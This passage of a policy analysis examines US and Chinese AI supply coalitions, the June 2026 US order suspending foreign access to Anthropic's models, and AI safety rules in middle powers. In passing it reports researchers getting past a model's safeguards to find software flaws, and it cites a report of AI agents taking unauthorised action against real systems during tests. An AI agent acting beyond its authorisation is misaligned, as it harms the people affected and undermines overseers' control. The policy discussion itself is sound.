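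This argument about signals is sound, but requiring members to give up WAICO is a poor way to apply it. Most members of Pax Silica never wanted to join WAICO, so their staying out reveals nothing new. A government that did leave would show that it cared about Washington's opinion, but not that it could track chips through its ports. Japanese and Norwegian companies helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers even though both countries were full members of CoCom. Malaysia, by contrast, could share a registry of chip importers with BIS while remaining neutral between the two organisations.

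The opposing argument is that exclusivity keeps out the states whose cooperation matters most. Chips reach China through Southeast Asia, and most governments there have not joined the American coalition or pledged to avoid Chinese bodies. Wong and colleagues advise them to resist the American call for allegiance, partly because Chinese models are cheaper and partly because Washington briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's leading models in June. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports that the analyst Rui Ma made a related point about the letter. Ma thinks that alliances do not last for ever, and that other countries are watching one power use supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology.

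This argument is weaker for Malaysia than for some other states. A forced choice of club would not drive Malaysia away from a body it had already declined to join, though it could make Malaysia less likely to join later or make cooperation with BIS harder to defend at home. The reversal between January and August may do more harm than the exclusivity. A government that joined because Helberg had disclaimed a purity test now has reason to expect further demands, and in the bargaining model that expectation lowers *p*, its confidence in the supplier.

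### Membership before and after August 2026

Under the permissive policy, Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. The newcomers included Qatar, the UAE, India and Kazakhstan, all of which keep substantial ties with China. After the leak, the known moves to join came from American allies. On 28 August the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026) proposed that Lithuania join. China had already downgraded relations with Lithuania over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius, so Lithuania would lose very little by accepting exclusivity. In November Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026).

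Allies have moved closer and no new hedging state is known to have joined, roughly as opponents of exclusivity would predict. But the hedging states that had already joined did not retreat. India, Qatar, the UAE and Singapore all signed the stronger declaration three months after the leak, which gives some support to the view that a firmer American line does no harm.

These changes are weak evidence for either side. Washington is not known to have sent the letter, so governments may have treated it as a rumour. WAICO did not exist before July, so the earlier period does not show how states behave when they can join both bodies. Governments also tend to sign at summits, so a few quiet months would have been normal after the June summit, when many joined at once. Other events, such as the November chip licensing rule, could have affected decisions, and the states keenest to join had probably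 already done so. Most importantly, the test counts signatures, none of which shows that a government has changed how it guards chips or screens investors.

Only one country belongs to both bodies, but even this is weak evidence that countries are sorting themselves into blocs. If 24 of the 193 members of the United Nations had joined one body at random and 29 had joined the other, three or four would be in both on average, and there would be about a one in eleven chance of an overlap of one or none.

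If Washington sends the letter and then expels Kazakhstan, it would show that it enforces the exclusivity rule, but the coalition would find it somewhat harder to get the minerals it wants. If it instead lets Kazakhstan keep both memberships because of its uranium, other governments would learn that they can negotiate exceptions if they have something scarce to sell.

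## Whether the suppliers keep their promises

A government that gives up Chinese suppliers for American ones, or the reverse, has to believe that the remaining suppliers will still sell to it years later. In 2026 both countries gave governments reason to doubt this. Washington cut every foreigner off from two leading AI models overnight, and Beijing drafted controls on exporting its AI technology.

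### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, mainly for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos that month, according to Fortune (2026).

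Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

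Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. But it applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, and to organisations incorporated abroad, so an Emirati ministry that had chosen American technology was in the same position as a Chinese one.

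The order's legal basis was uncertain because it was unclear whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet exports anything. The user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training its own system on the answers.

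Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but a week later only some "trusted" American organisations had Mythos, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Anthropic's foreign partners in cyber defence were therefore without Mythos for longer than the requirement lasted.

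A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from China.

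A government could reasonably forgive an 18-day interruption over a safety concern, and might even be glad of the check, but the order was not quite a one-off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He also said such letters did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licences do (S&P Global, 2026).

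### American chips for China

Governments that Washington has asked to avoid Chinese companies also notice what it lets American companies sell to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into its rules. It now judges each application for a licence to send such chips to China on its merits, where before it presumed that it would refuse. The exporter has to show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and it may send China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

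The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company may get a licence to put H200s in its data centre in Shanghai, but should expect a refusal for one it owns in Malaysia. The reason may be bureaucratic, since BIS wrote the new conditions only for exports to China and Macau, but a Malaysian minister would still find the difference hard to explain to investors.

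Partners still have an advantage, because the rule covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, about half that of the Blackwell chips G42 and Humain may buy. But the advantage is smaller than in 2023, when G42 gave up its Huawei servers.

The sales also affect what China can offer hedging states. Nvidia's chips may take customers from Huawei and slow its progress, which would keep Chinese hardware a weak fallback. But the chips also help Chinese laboratories train better open models, which makes Chinese software a stronger one. The effect on software would probably reach hedging states sooner, because anyone can download an open model the day it comes out.

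### China's limits on its own exports

China's reputation for supplying technology without conditions has also suffered. Potkin reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The people who described the talks said the limits might apply only to future models.

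The proposal announced on 16 October was milder. It covered 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls excluded technology already in the public domain, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although the public could comment until 15 November. An account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October.

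ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that Beijing wants closer oversight when someone transfers a model or runs it on servers abroad. Hedging states prefer to use Chinese models this way. India's plan for DeepSeek and Aramco Digital's installation in Dammam both rely on local servers. A Chinese company's online service is exempt from the closer oversight, but it sends data out of the user's country, and the company can switch it off.

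In April, Beijing also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. A hedging state that welcomes such companies may be dealing with Beijing too.

China has gone further in minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and forbade other countries' companies to pass them on. In October 2025 it announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It suspended that rule for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce. The rule closely resembled the American re-export controls that Beijing denounces, and a factory in Thailand could have been subject to both.

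With Huawei's AI chips, supply is a bigger worry than Chinese policy. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Kessler had reason to play down a competitor, but Huawei has been slow to sell these chips abroad. A government that gave up Nvidia for Huawei would have to wait for chips behind China's own laboratories.

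### What a downloaded model protects

Neither supplier can recall a model that someone has already downloaded. Fortune (2026) observed during the June order that open models are outside the control of both developers and governments, and expected the order to increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief, that wide adoption of Chinese open models may change which countries rely on each other.

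This protection weakens over time, however. A ministry with its own copy of a DeepSeek model can keep translating documents for years, but a two-year-old copy is little help against attackers who have this year's models. If Beijing withheld the next generation of models from foreign users, they would notice the loss gradually. They would also still need chips to run their copies, and most of those chips are American.

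Some of the two suppliers' products can be cut off faster than others. Access to an American model offered as an online service can end in an evening. American chips keep working after an embargo, though they age and need software updates. Open weights last longest of the three, which gives hedging states a good reason to combine American hardware with Chinese open-weight models, as Humain has done.

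### When a threat works and what it costs

A threat to cut off supply can change a government's behaviour quickly. G42 broke with Huawei largely because it feared losing its supply from Nvidia. The June order made no demands of foreign governments, so it could not win concessions from them. Anything it achieved was with American AI companies, while some of the harm fell on customers in India and the Gulf.

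That lowers the value of exclusive deals the most. In the bargaining model, the state with a fallback of 4 and safeguards that cost 2 signs an exclusive deal only if it puts *p*, the chance of continued American supply, at 70 percent or more. Without exclusivity, 40 percent is enough. The order also weakens the argument that a state can raise *p* by choosing a side, because Washington's closest allies lost Fable at the same time as everyone else.

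China's curbs have the opposite effect, because a state loses less by giving up a less reliable China. But when both suppliers are unreliable, having both becomes more valuable for any task that either could do. If each has a 90 percent chance of delivering, a state that relies on one goes without 10 percent of the time, and a state with both goes without 1 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, the figures are 30 and 9 percent. These figures assume that the two fail independently, but a war over Taiwan could stop both at once.

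The evidence on trust consists mostly of what leaders have said. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could cut off access overnight. Prime Minister Modi told the meeting that democracies needed the most advanced models to protect critical infrastructure, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Both leaders wanted surer access to American AI, and neither called for less of it. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on supplying advanced models abroad through "trusted partners".

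Actions since June support the same conclusion. Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia in October, and India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Governments can distrust a supplier and still buy from it if nobody else sells anything as good, so lost trust may affect their choices only when a good alternative appears.

Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people across Southeast Asia whether the region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5 percent picked China, and in 2025, 52.3 percent picked the United States. This is limited evidence, because the question is about alignment in general, not AI, and the 2025 poll preceded Trump's April tariffs. The results still suggest that an ultimatum would split the region's elites roughly in half.

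### How hedging states insure themselves

Buying from several suppliers is the most common precaution. Wong and colleagues think Southeast Asia can draw on both American and Chinese technology "to a surprising degree". Mixing suppliers works best for models, which a competent team can swap in weeks, and worst for chips. It also requires skilled people, and Malaysia, for example, needs 50,000 engineers but produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year.

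The June order strengthened the case for national data centres and models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and that within days of the order Indians were debating wider use of open and Chinese models and a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year for AI. The IndiaAI Mission's whole budget is about a fifth of what that fund would provide in one year. In the Philippines, which belongs to Pax Silica, the columnist Javier (2026) drew a similar lesson in *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty*.

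A national data centre protects a state against an order like June's, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs in Hyderabad. India would still be exposed to a chip embargo, since most of the machines in Hyderabad use Nvidia chips. It has reduced its dependence on American models by spending more on American chips, which is sensible if it thinks Washington is more willing to cut off models than chips.

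Contracts offer less protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services there, and would write that promise into their contracts. Such a clause would not have kept Fable running, because Anthropic had to comply with the order the same evening. A contract is more useful for settling what happens after a suspension, such as which substitute the supplier provides and how customers get their data out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to list every system that relied on the suspended models and prepare to reroute it.

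Governments have obtained better terms in other fields. After India lost American fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant, it secured an American commitment in their 2007 nuclear agreement to support a fuel reserve against interruptions. The equivalent for AI might be a copy of a model's weights, kept in a guarded vault inside the country, that officials could use if the service stopped. American laboratories would worry about theft, so they would probably agree only under strict security conditions.

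Some governments have bought shares in the suppliers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatari and Singaporean sovereign wealth funds had invested in Anthropic before the June order. The shares may be a good investment and may bring useful information, but they did not exempt Qataris or Singaporeans from the order, because it came from the US government rather than from Anthropic.

### What would make a promise firmer

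Washington could start by publishing its grounds for withdrawing a model. In June nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable had failed. Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If BIS adopted something similar, foreign customers could judge the risk of losing a service. The companies have an interest in a high threshold, which is a reason for the government to set the numbers itself.

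Even short notice would also help. Moving to another model within 30 days would inconvenience a hospital, but having to move in one evening may cause an emergency. The government would need an exception for real emergencies, and it would be tempted to use the exception every time. Testing before release avoids much of this problem, because nobody yet depends on the model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for this, under which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early use. Foreign governments would find the scheme more reassuring if the government published how one of their power companies could become a trusted partner.

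Legislation is more binding than a letter, and Anthropic has asked for a statutory process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. But Congress has broken supply promises too. Its 1978 nuclear law cut off supplies to India's Tarapur nuclear plant. Its 1985 amendments, by contrast, gave Austria and Finland a legal claim to better licences once their controls met a standard. A law would make American promises more reliable if it protected existing contracts and specified what partners would receive for meeting a condition.

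China could do much the same by finalising its October proposal with the exemptions intact. It at least published a draft and invited comments, which Washington did not do before the June order. But a Chinese ministry can revise its own catalogue, and a foreign customer is unlikely to overturn the decision in a Chinese court. For hedging states, the firmest Chinese commitment is the release of model weights, because Beijing cannot take it back.

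## AI safety commitments compared with security conditions

Washington's bargaining with hedging states has mostly concerned China, with conditions on who may buy AI chips, who may rent them and which organisations a partner may join. A government could meet all of these conditions and still run untested AI systems. These bargains rarely include AI safety commitments, which hedging states have mostly adopted elsewhere, usually in voluntary form.

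### Sorting the published terms

The table sorts the published or reported terms of the main American deals and rules into security conditions and safety conditions. The Gulf deals have unpublished terms, so their entries are the least certain.

| Deal or rule | Security conditions | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 agreement, 2024 | Customer screening, audits of data centres | Model testing, ban on surveillance uses |
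| AI Diffusion Rule, terms for large operators, 2025 | Guarded sites, vetted staff, limits on storing model weights | Prohibited uses, human rights safeguards |
| Trade agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia, 2025–26 | Alignment with US export controls (Malaysia), trusted network suppliers (Indonesia) | None reported |
| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Unspecified security and reporting requirements | None published |
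| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure | None |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | "Trusted" models and networks, undefined | None |
| Licence-free chips for the UAE, July 2026 | Approved buyers only, barred end users | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of technology and infrastructure, working group on securing advanced AI | None reported |
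| Chip rule of November 2026 | Licences, reports, limit on renting to Chinese companies | None |

Only two of the nine contain safety conditions. One is an agreement between companies, and BIS never enforced the other. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have made large operators responsible for preventing a list of prohibited uses of controlled goods. An applicant also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. That requirement was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. These terms restrict what people do with the chips, so an operator could have met them without testing a model.

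The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given much more attention to the physical security of data centres than to the safety of AI models. Its July rule for the UAE lets approved American AI companies import thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment for their data centres without individual licences, according to the Federal Register text. When another company in the UAE applies for approval, BIS will weigh American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. The rule has no criterion for the models the company plans to run. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS required independent testing of the chips but not of the models.

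When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it called the chips "super intelligence" technology but justified the rule entirely by the need to stop countries under restrictions from getting around them. The rule also abolished the export control on the weights of advanced closed models, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Some American texts lean towards fewer safety rules. Signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* support a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Bahrain signed it without belonging to Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. India had accepted similar wording in a bilateral statement in February. The Lokmat Times reported that Jacob Helberg described that statement as a pledge to "adopt and mainstream" rules that promote innovation. Neither text forbids mandatory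 testing, and a government could argue that testing helps growth because customers buy products they trust. But an Indian official who proposed a strict testing law would now have to make that argument to Washington as well as to Indian companies.

In the published terms, the demands in bloc bargaining have mostly been for security against China. The G42 agreement is the main exception.

### How middle powers govern AI

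Most governments that write AI rules have no leading AI laboratory to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen countries and territories in this position, including India, Singapore, the UAE and Brazil. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They found 101 qualifying documents.

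The study sorted the documents' provisions into four areas: assessing risks to society, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. It recorded a provision as absent only after a completed search, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The gap is widest for testing, where six of 136 provisions were binding. Four of those six require someone to carry out a check. Two are from the EU, one is from South Korea, and one covers AI in Brazil's courts. Ninety of the 136 allow an organisation to assess itself.

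Only 27 provisions dealt with reporting serious incidents, and 19 of those set no consequence for failing to report. India had five, as many as the EU. The UAE had 32 provisions in the other three areas and none on reporting. It also had ten of the 24 prohibitions on what an AI system can do, rather than how people use it, though prohibitions of this kind are mostly voluntary.

Hedging does not seem to explain why the rules are weak. Japan, a close American ally, had provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. Canada also relies on guidance. One Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the main frontier developers have not signed it.

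The study covers only what documents require, so it can't show whether anyone files the reports. Its counts of provisions measure how much a government has written more than how strict it is. It also leaves out defence, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which has the strictest AI law in Southeast Asia.

### National rules, binding and voluntary

| Government or body | Main text | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AI Verify testing framework and generative AI framework | Voluntary |
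| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary |
| India | Rules for online intermediaries, 2026 | Binding |
| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024, extended to generative AI in 2025 | Voluntary |
| UAE | AI Ethics Principles, 2022 | Voluntary |
| Dubai's international financial centre | Certification of AI systems that process personal data | Binding inside the zone |
| Saudi Arabia | AI Ethics Principles, 2023 | Voluntary |
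| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026 | Binding |

Singapore has put most of its effort into testing methods. AI Verify gives companies tests to run on their own systems, and a 2026 starter kit does the same for applications built on language models. According to Schwab and colleagues, AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks. In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise that tested how models' safeguards held up in ten languages. These measures place no obligations on developers. The firmest commitment Schwab and colleagues found was the government's promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself.

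India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and spread the work across universities and research bodies. Like the British and Canadian institutes, it has no enforcement powers, so it can find a dangerous flaw but cannot order anyone to fix it. India's 2025 guidelines call for human approval before an autonomous AI system takes a critical action. Testing and independent audits of AI in finance remain a committee's recommendations.

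India goes further on reporting. Its computer emergency team lists AI-assisted attacks among the incidents that must be reported within six hours under an existing rule. Binding rules also require online intermediaries to report AI-generated material when it involves an offence that another law already makes reportable. Intermediaries that fail to do so risk losing their legal immunity for what users post. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found a binding duty on private companies to report AI incidents only in India, and that duty doesn't apply to the model's developer.

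ASEAN's AI guide sets out principles such as transparency, safety and human control, which each member can apply as it likes. A common binding text was never likely, because ASEAN includes both Singapore, which has a large testing programme, and countries with almost no AI regulators. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders also endorsed a regional AI safety network, where less equipped members can get help.

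The Gulf's general AI principles are voluntary, and the rules with some force come from regulators that already had power over the companies concerned. The Emirati central bank, for example, expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This extends ordinary supervision of bank suppliers to AI. It would catch a chatbot vendor with careless security but gives the central bank no power over a laboratory training models in Abu Dhabi.

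Vietnam's AI law is the clearest exception to the pattern of voluntary commitments. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must show that they comply, and developers, suppliers and users must handle and report serious incidents. These duties apply to American and Chinese suppliers alike, so the law doesn't interfere with Vietnam's hedging. Systems already in use have until at least March 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce the law.

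### Military AI

Washington has asked other governments for safety commitments on military AI separately from its technology deals. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, calls for testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty governments had endorsed it by late 2024, including Singapore and Bahrain but not India, Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

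A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was open to both blocs from the start. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 Call to Action in The Hague. About sixty governments, not including China, endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, and the United States and China both declined. Singapore endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, while India has endorsed none of the three.

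Votes on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, follow a similar pattern. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution calling for urgent action on them. India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against it, while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China abstained. No Southeast Asian government opposed it or abstained. India argues that the talks belong in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. India abstained on a follow-up resolution in 2024. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against another in 2025.

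These positions depend little on whose technology a state buys. India joined Pax Silica about two weeks after the A Coruña summit. The UAE has voluntary principles against AI that autonomously hurts people, but it abstained on weapons designed to do so. Governments that expect to build or buy such weapons seem reluctant to accept limits on them from either bloc.

### Forums open to both blocs

Civilian safety commitments have spread most widely when states could join without taking sides. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of the most advanced models, had the support of the United States, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China did not join the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but one of its leading developers, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments there, as did American companies,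 G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The signatories promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

Singapore has deliberately used its position between the blocs. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of American laboratories and Chinese universities. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It is not binding, and researchers rather than governments signed it, but it shows that scientists from rival countries could agree on which safety problems to work on. This may be because neither side loses its lead when the other learns to stop a system from misbehaving.

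Tran argues that such cooperation can go further than the politics suggests. Drug regulators have never needed to know exactly how every drug works, because they rely on trials, staged approval and monitoring after sale. AI regulators could likewise rely on tests and records without seeing inside each other's models. Tran names India, Singapore and South Korea as countries that could mediate between the regulatory systems.

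Open forums usually produce weaker texts. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's text in Paris. But the New Delhi declaration is voluntary and focuses on access, skills and economic benefits, whereas the Bletchley text focused on severe risks. India wanted a summit about development, so American and Chinese preferences weren't the only reason for the change.

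Narrower groups do more technical work. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Singapore and the United States but not China or India, and its members test models together. It has since dropped "safety" from its name. The Council of Europe's framework convention is the only binding international treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven non-European states that negotiated it were from South or Southeast Asia, and the Gulf monarchies were not among them either.

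Rival forums have begun to divide the field, though not yet on safety. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and China's WAICO is about access and standards as well as governance. A government can belong to either and still send scientists to Singapore. The leaked American letter objects to "duplicative initiatives", which could become a problem if WAICO starts to set testing standards. If Washington then treated adopting those standards as disloyal, a hedging state would have to choose between test methods for political reasons, and companies might have to test the same model twice.

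### Whether voluntary texts matter without chips

Sceptics reply that declarations spread because a state can endorse one without giving up customers, admitting inspectors or facing a penalty for ignoring it. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that countries without frontier laboratories have little power over how companies develop models and should concentrate on how people use them. On this view, a country that controls advanced chips is one of the few actors that can enforce a safety rule, since it can withhold further shipments.

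The history of nuclear supply supports part of this. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur because it wanted the fuel, and the inspections continued after the American supply ended. No summit declaration on AI has a comparable record. The low share of binding provisions in middle powers' rules also supports the sceptics' view, although a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

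Leverage over chips helps safety only if the supplier uses it for that purpose, and the published terms show that Washington has hardly done so. It also has little effect on someone running a downloaded open model on a few machines. Vietnam wrote its binding AI law without any known demand from a chip supplier, presumably because its government wanted control over AI used on its own citizens. A voluntary text can also prepare for a binding one, because test methods take years to develop and a regulator who later wants to require a test will need one that works.

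Chips and domestic law could therefore support each other. In the bargaining model, a testing duty that costs a state 1 and prevents harm the state values at 1 adds nothing to *c*, the cost of safeguards, so even a state with a good fallback could accept it. In the model's first example, adding an exclusion demand would reduce the maximum the state would accept by 3, so a supplier that wanted testing would do better to ask for it separately from exclusion.

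### What a supplier could ask for next

Washington could make model testing a condition of large chip licences. An operator would have to test any model above a certain size for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, preferably with the host country's own institute doing some of the work. No hedging state is known to have accepted this as a condition of supply. The closest case is G42, which adopted Microsoft's testing policies and whose own 2025 safety framework covers biological and cyber risks. American companies would train many of the largest models in Gulf data centres, so Washington would be requiring them to run tests abroad that are voluntary at home.

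Incident reporting would be easier to accept, because India and Vietnam already require some of it. G42 must already tell BIS when it breaches a licence, and a similar clause could cover serious harm from a model. The hard part is defining which incidents must be reported. As Schwab and colleagues point out, an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may fall outside reporting rules that governments borrowed from other fields. They cite a July 2026 account by Britain's AI Security Institute of nineteen cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. A duty that starts only when someone suffers serious harm could miss many such events.

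Protecting model weights would serve both security and safety, since someone who steals a model can also remove its safeguards. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a verified operator could have stored the most advanced closed weights only in top-tier countries, or in data centres elsewhere that companies based in those countries owned or ran. An Emirati or Indian company could have earned more chips through good security, but it still could not have held such weights in its own data centre at home. With that control gone, protection depends largely on contracts between laboratories and their hosts. G42's framework includes measures for guarding weights, but no hedging government is publicly known to have agreed to a standard for them. Governments that want a guarded local copy of a foreign model, as insurance against another sudden cut-off, would have good reason to offer such a standard.
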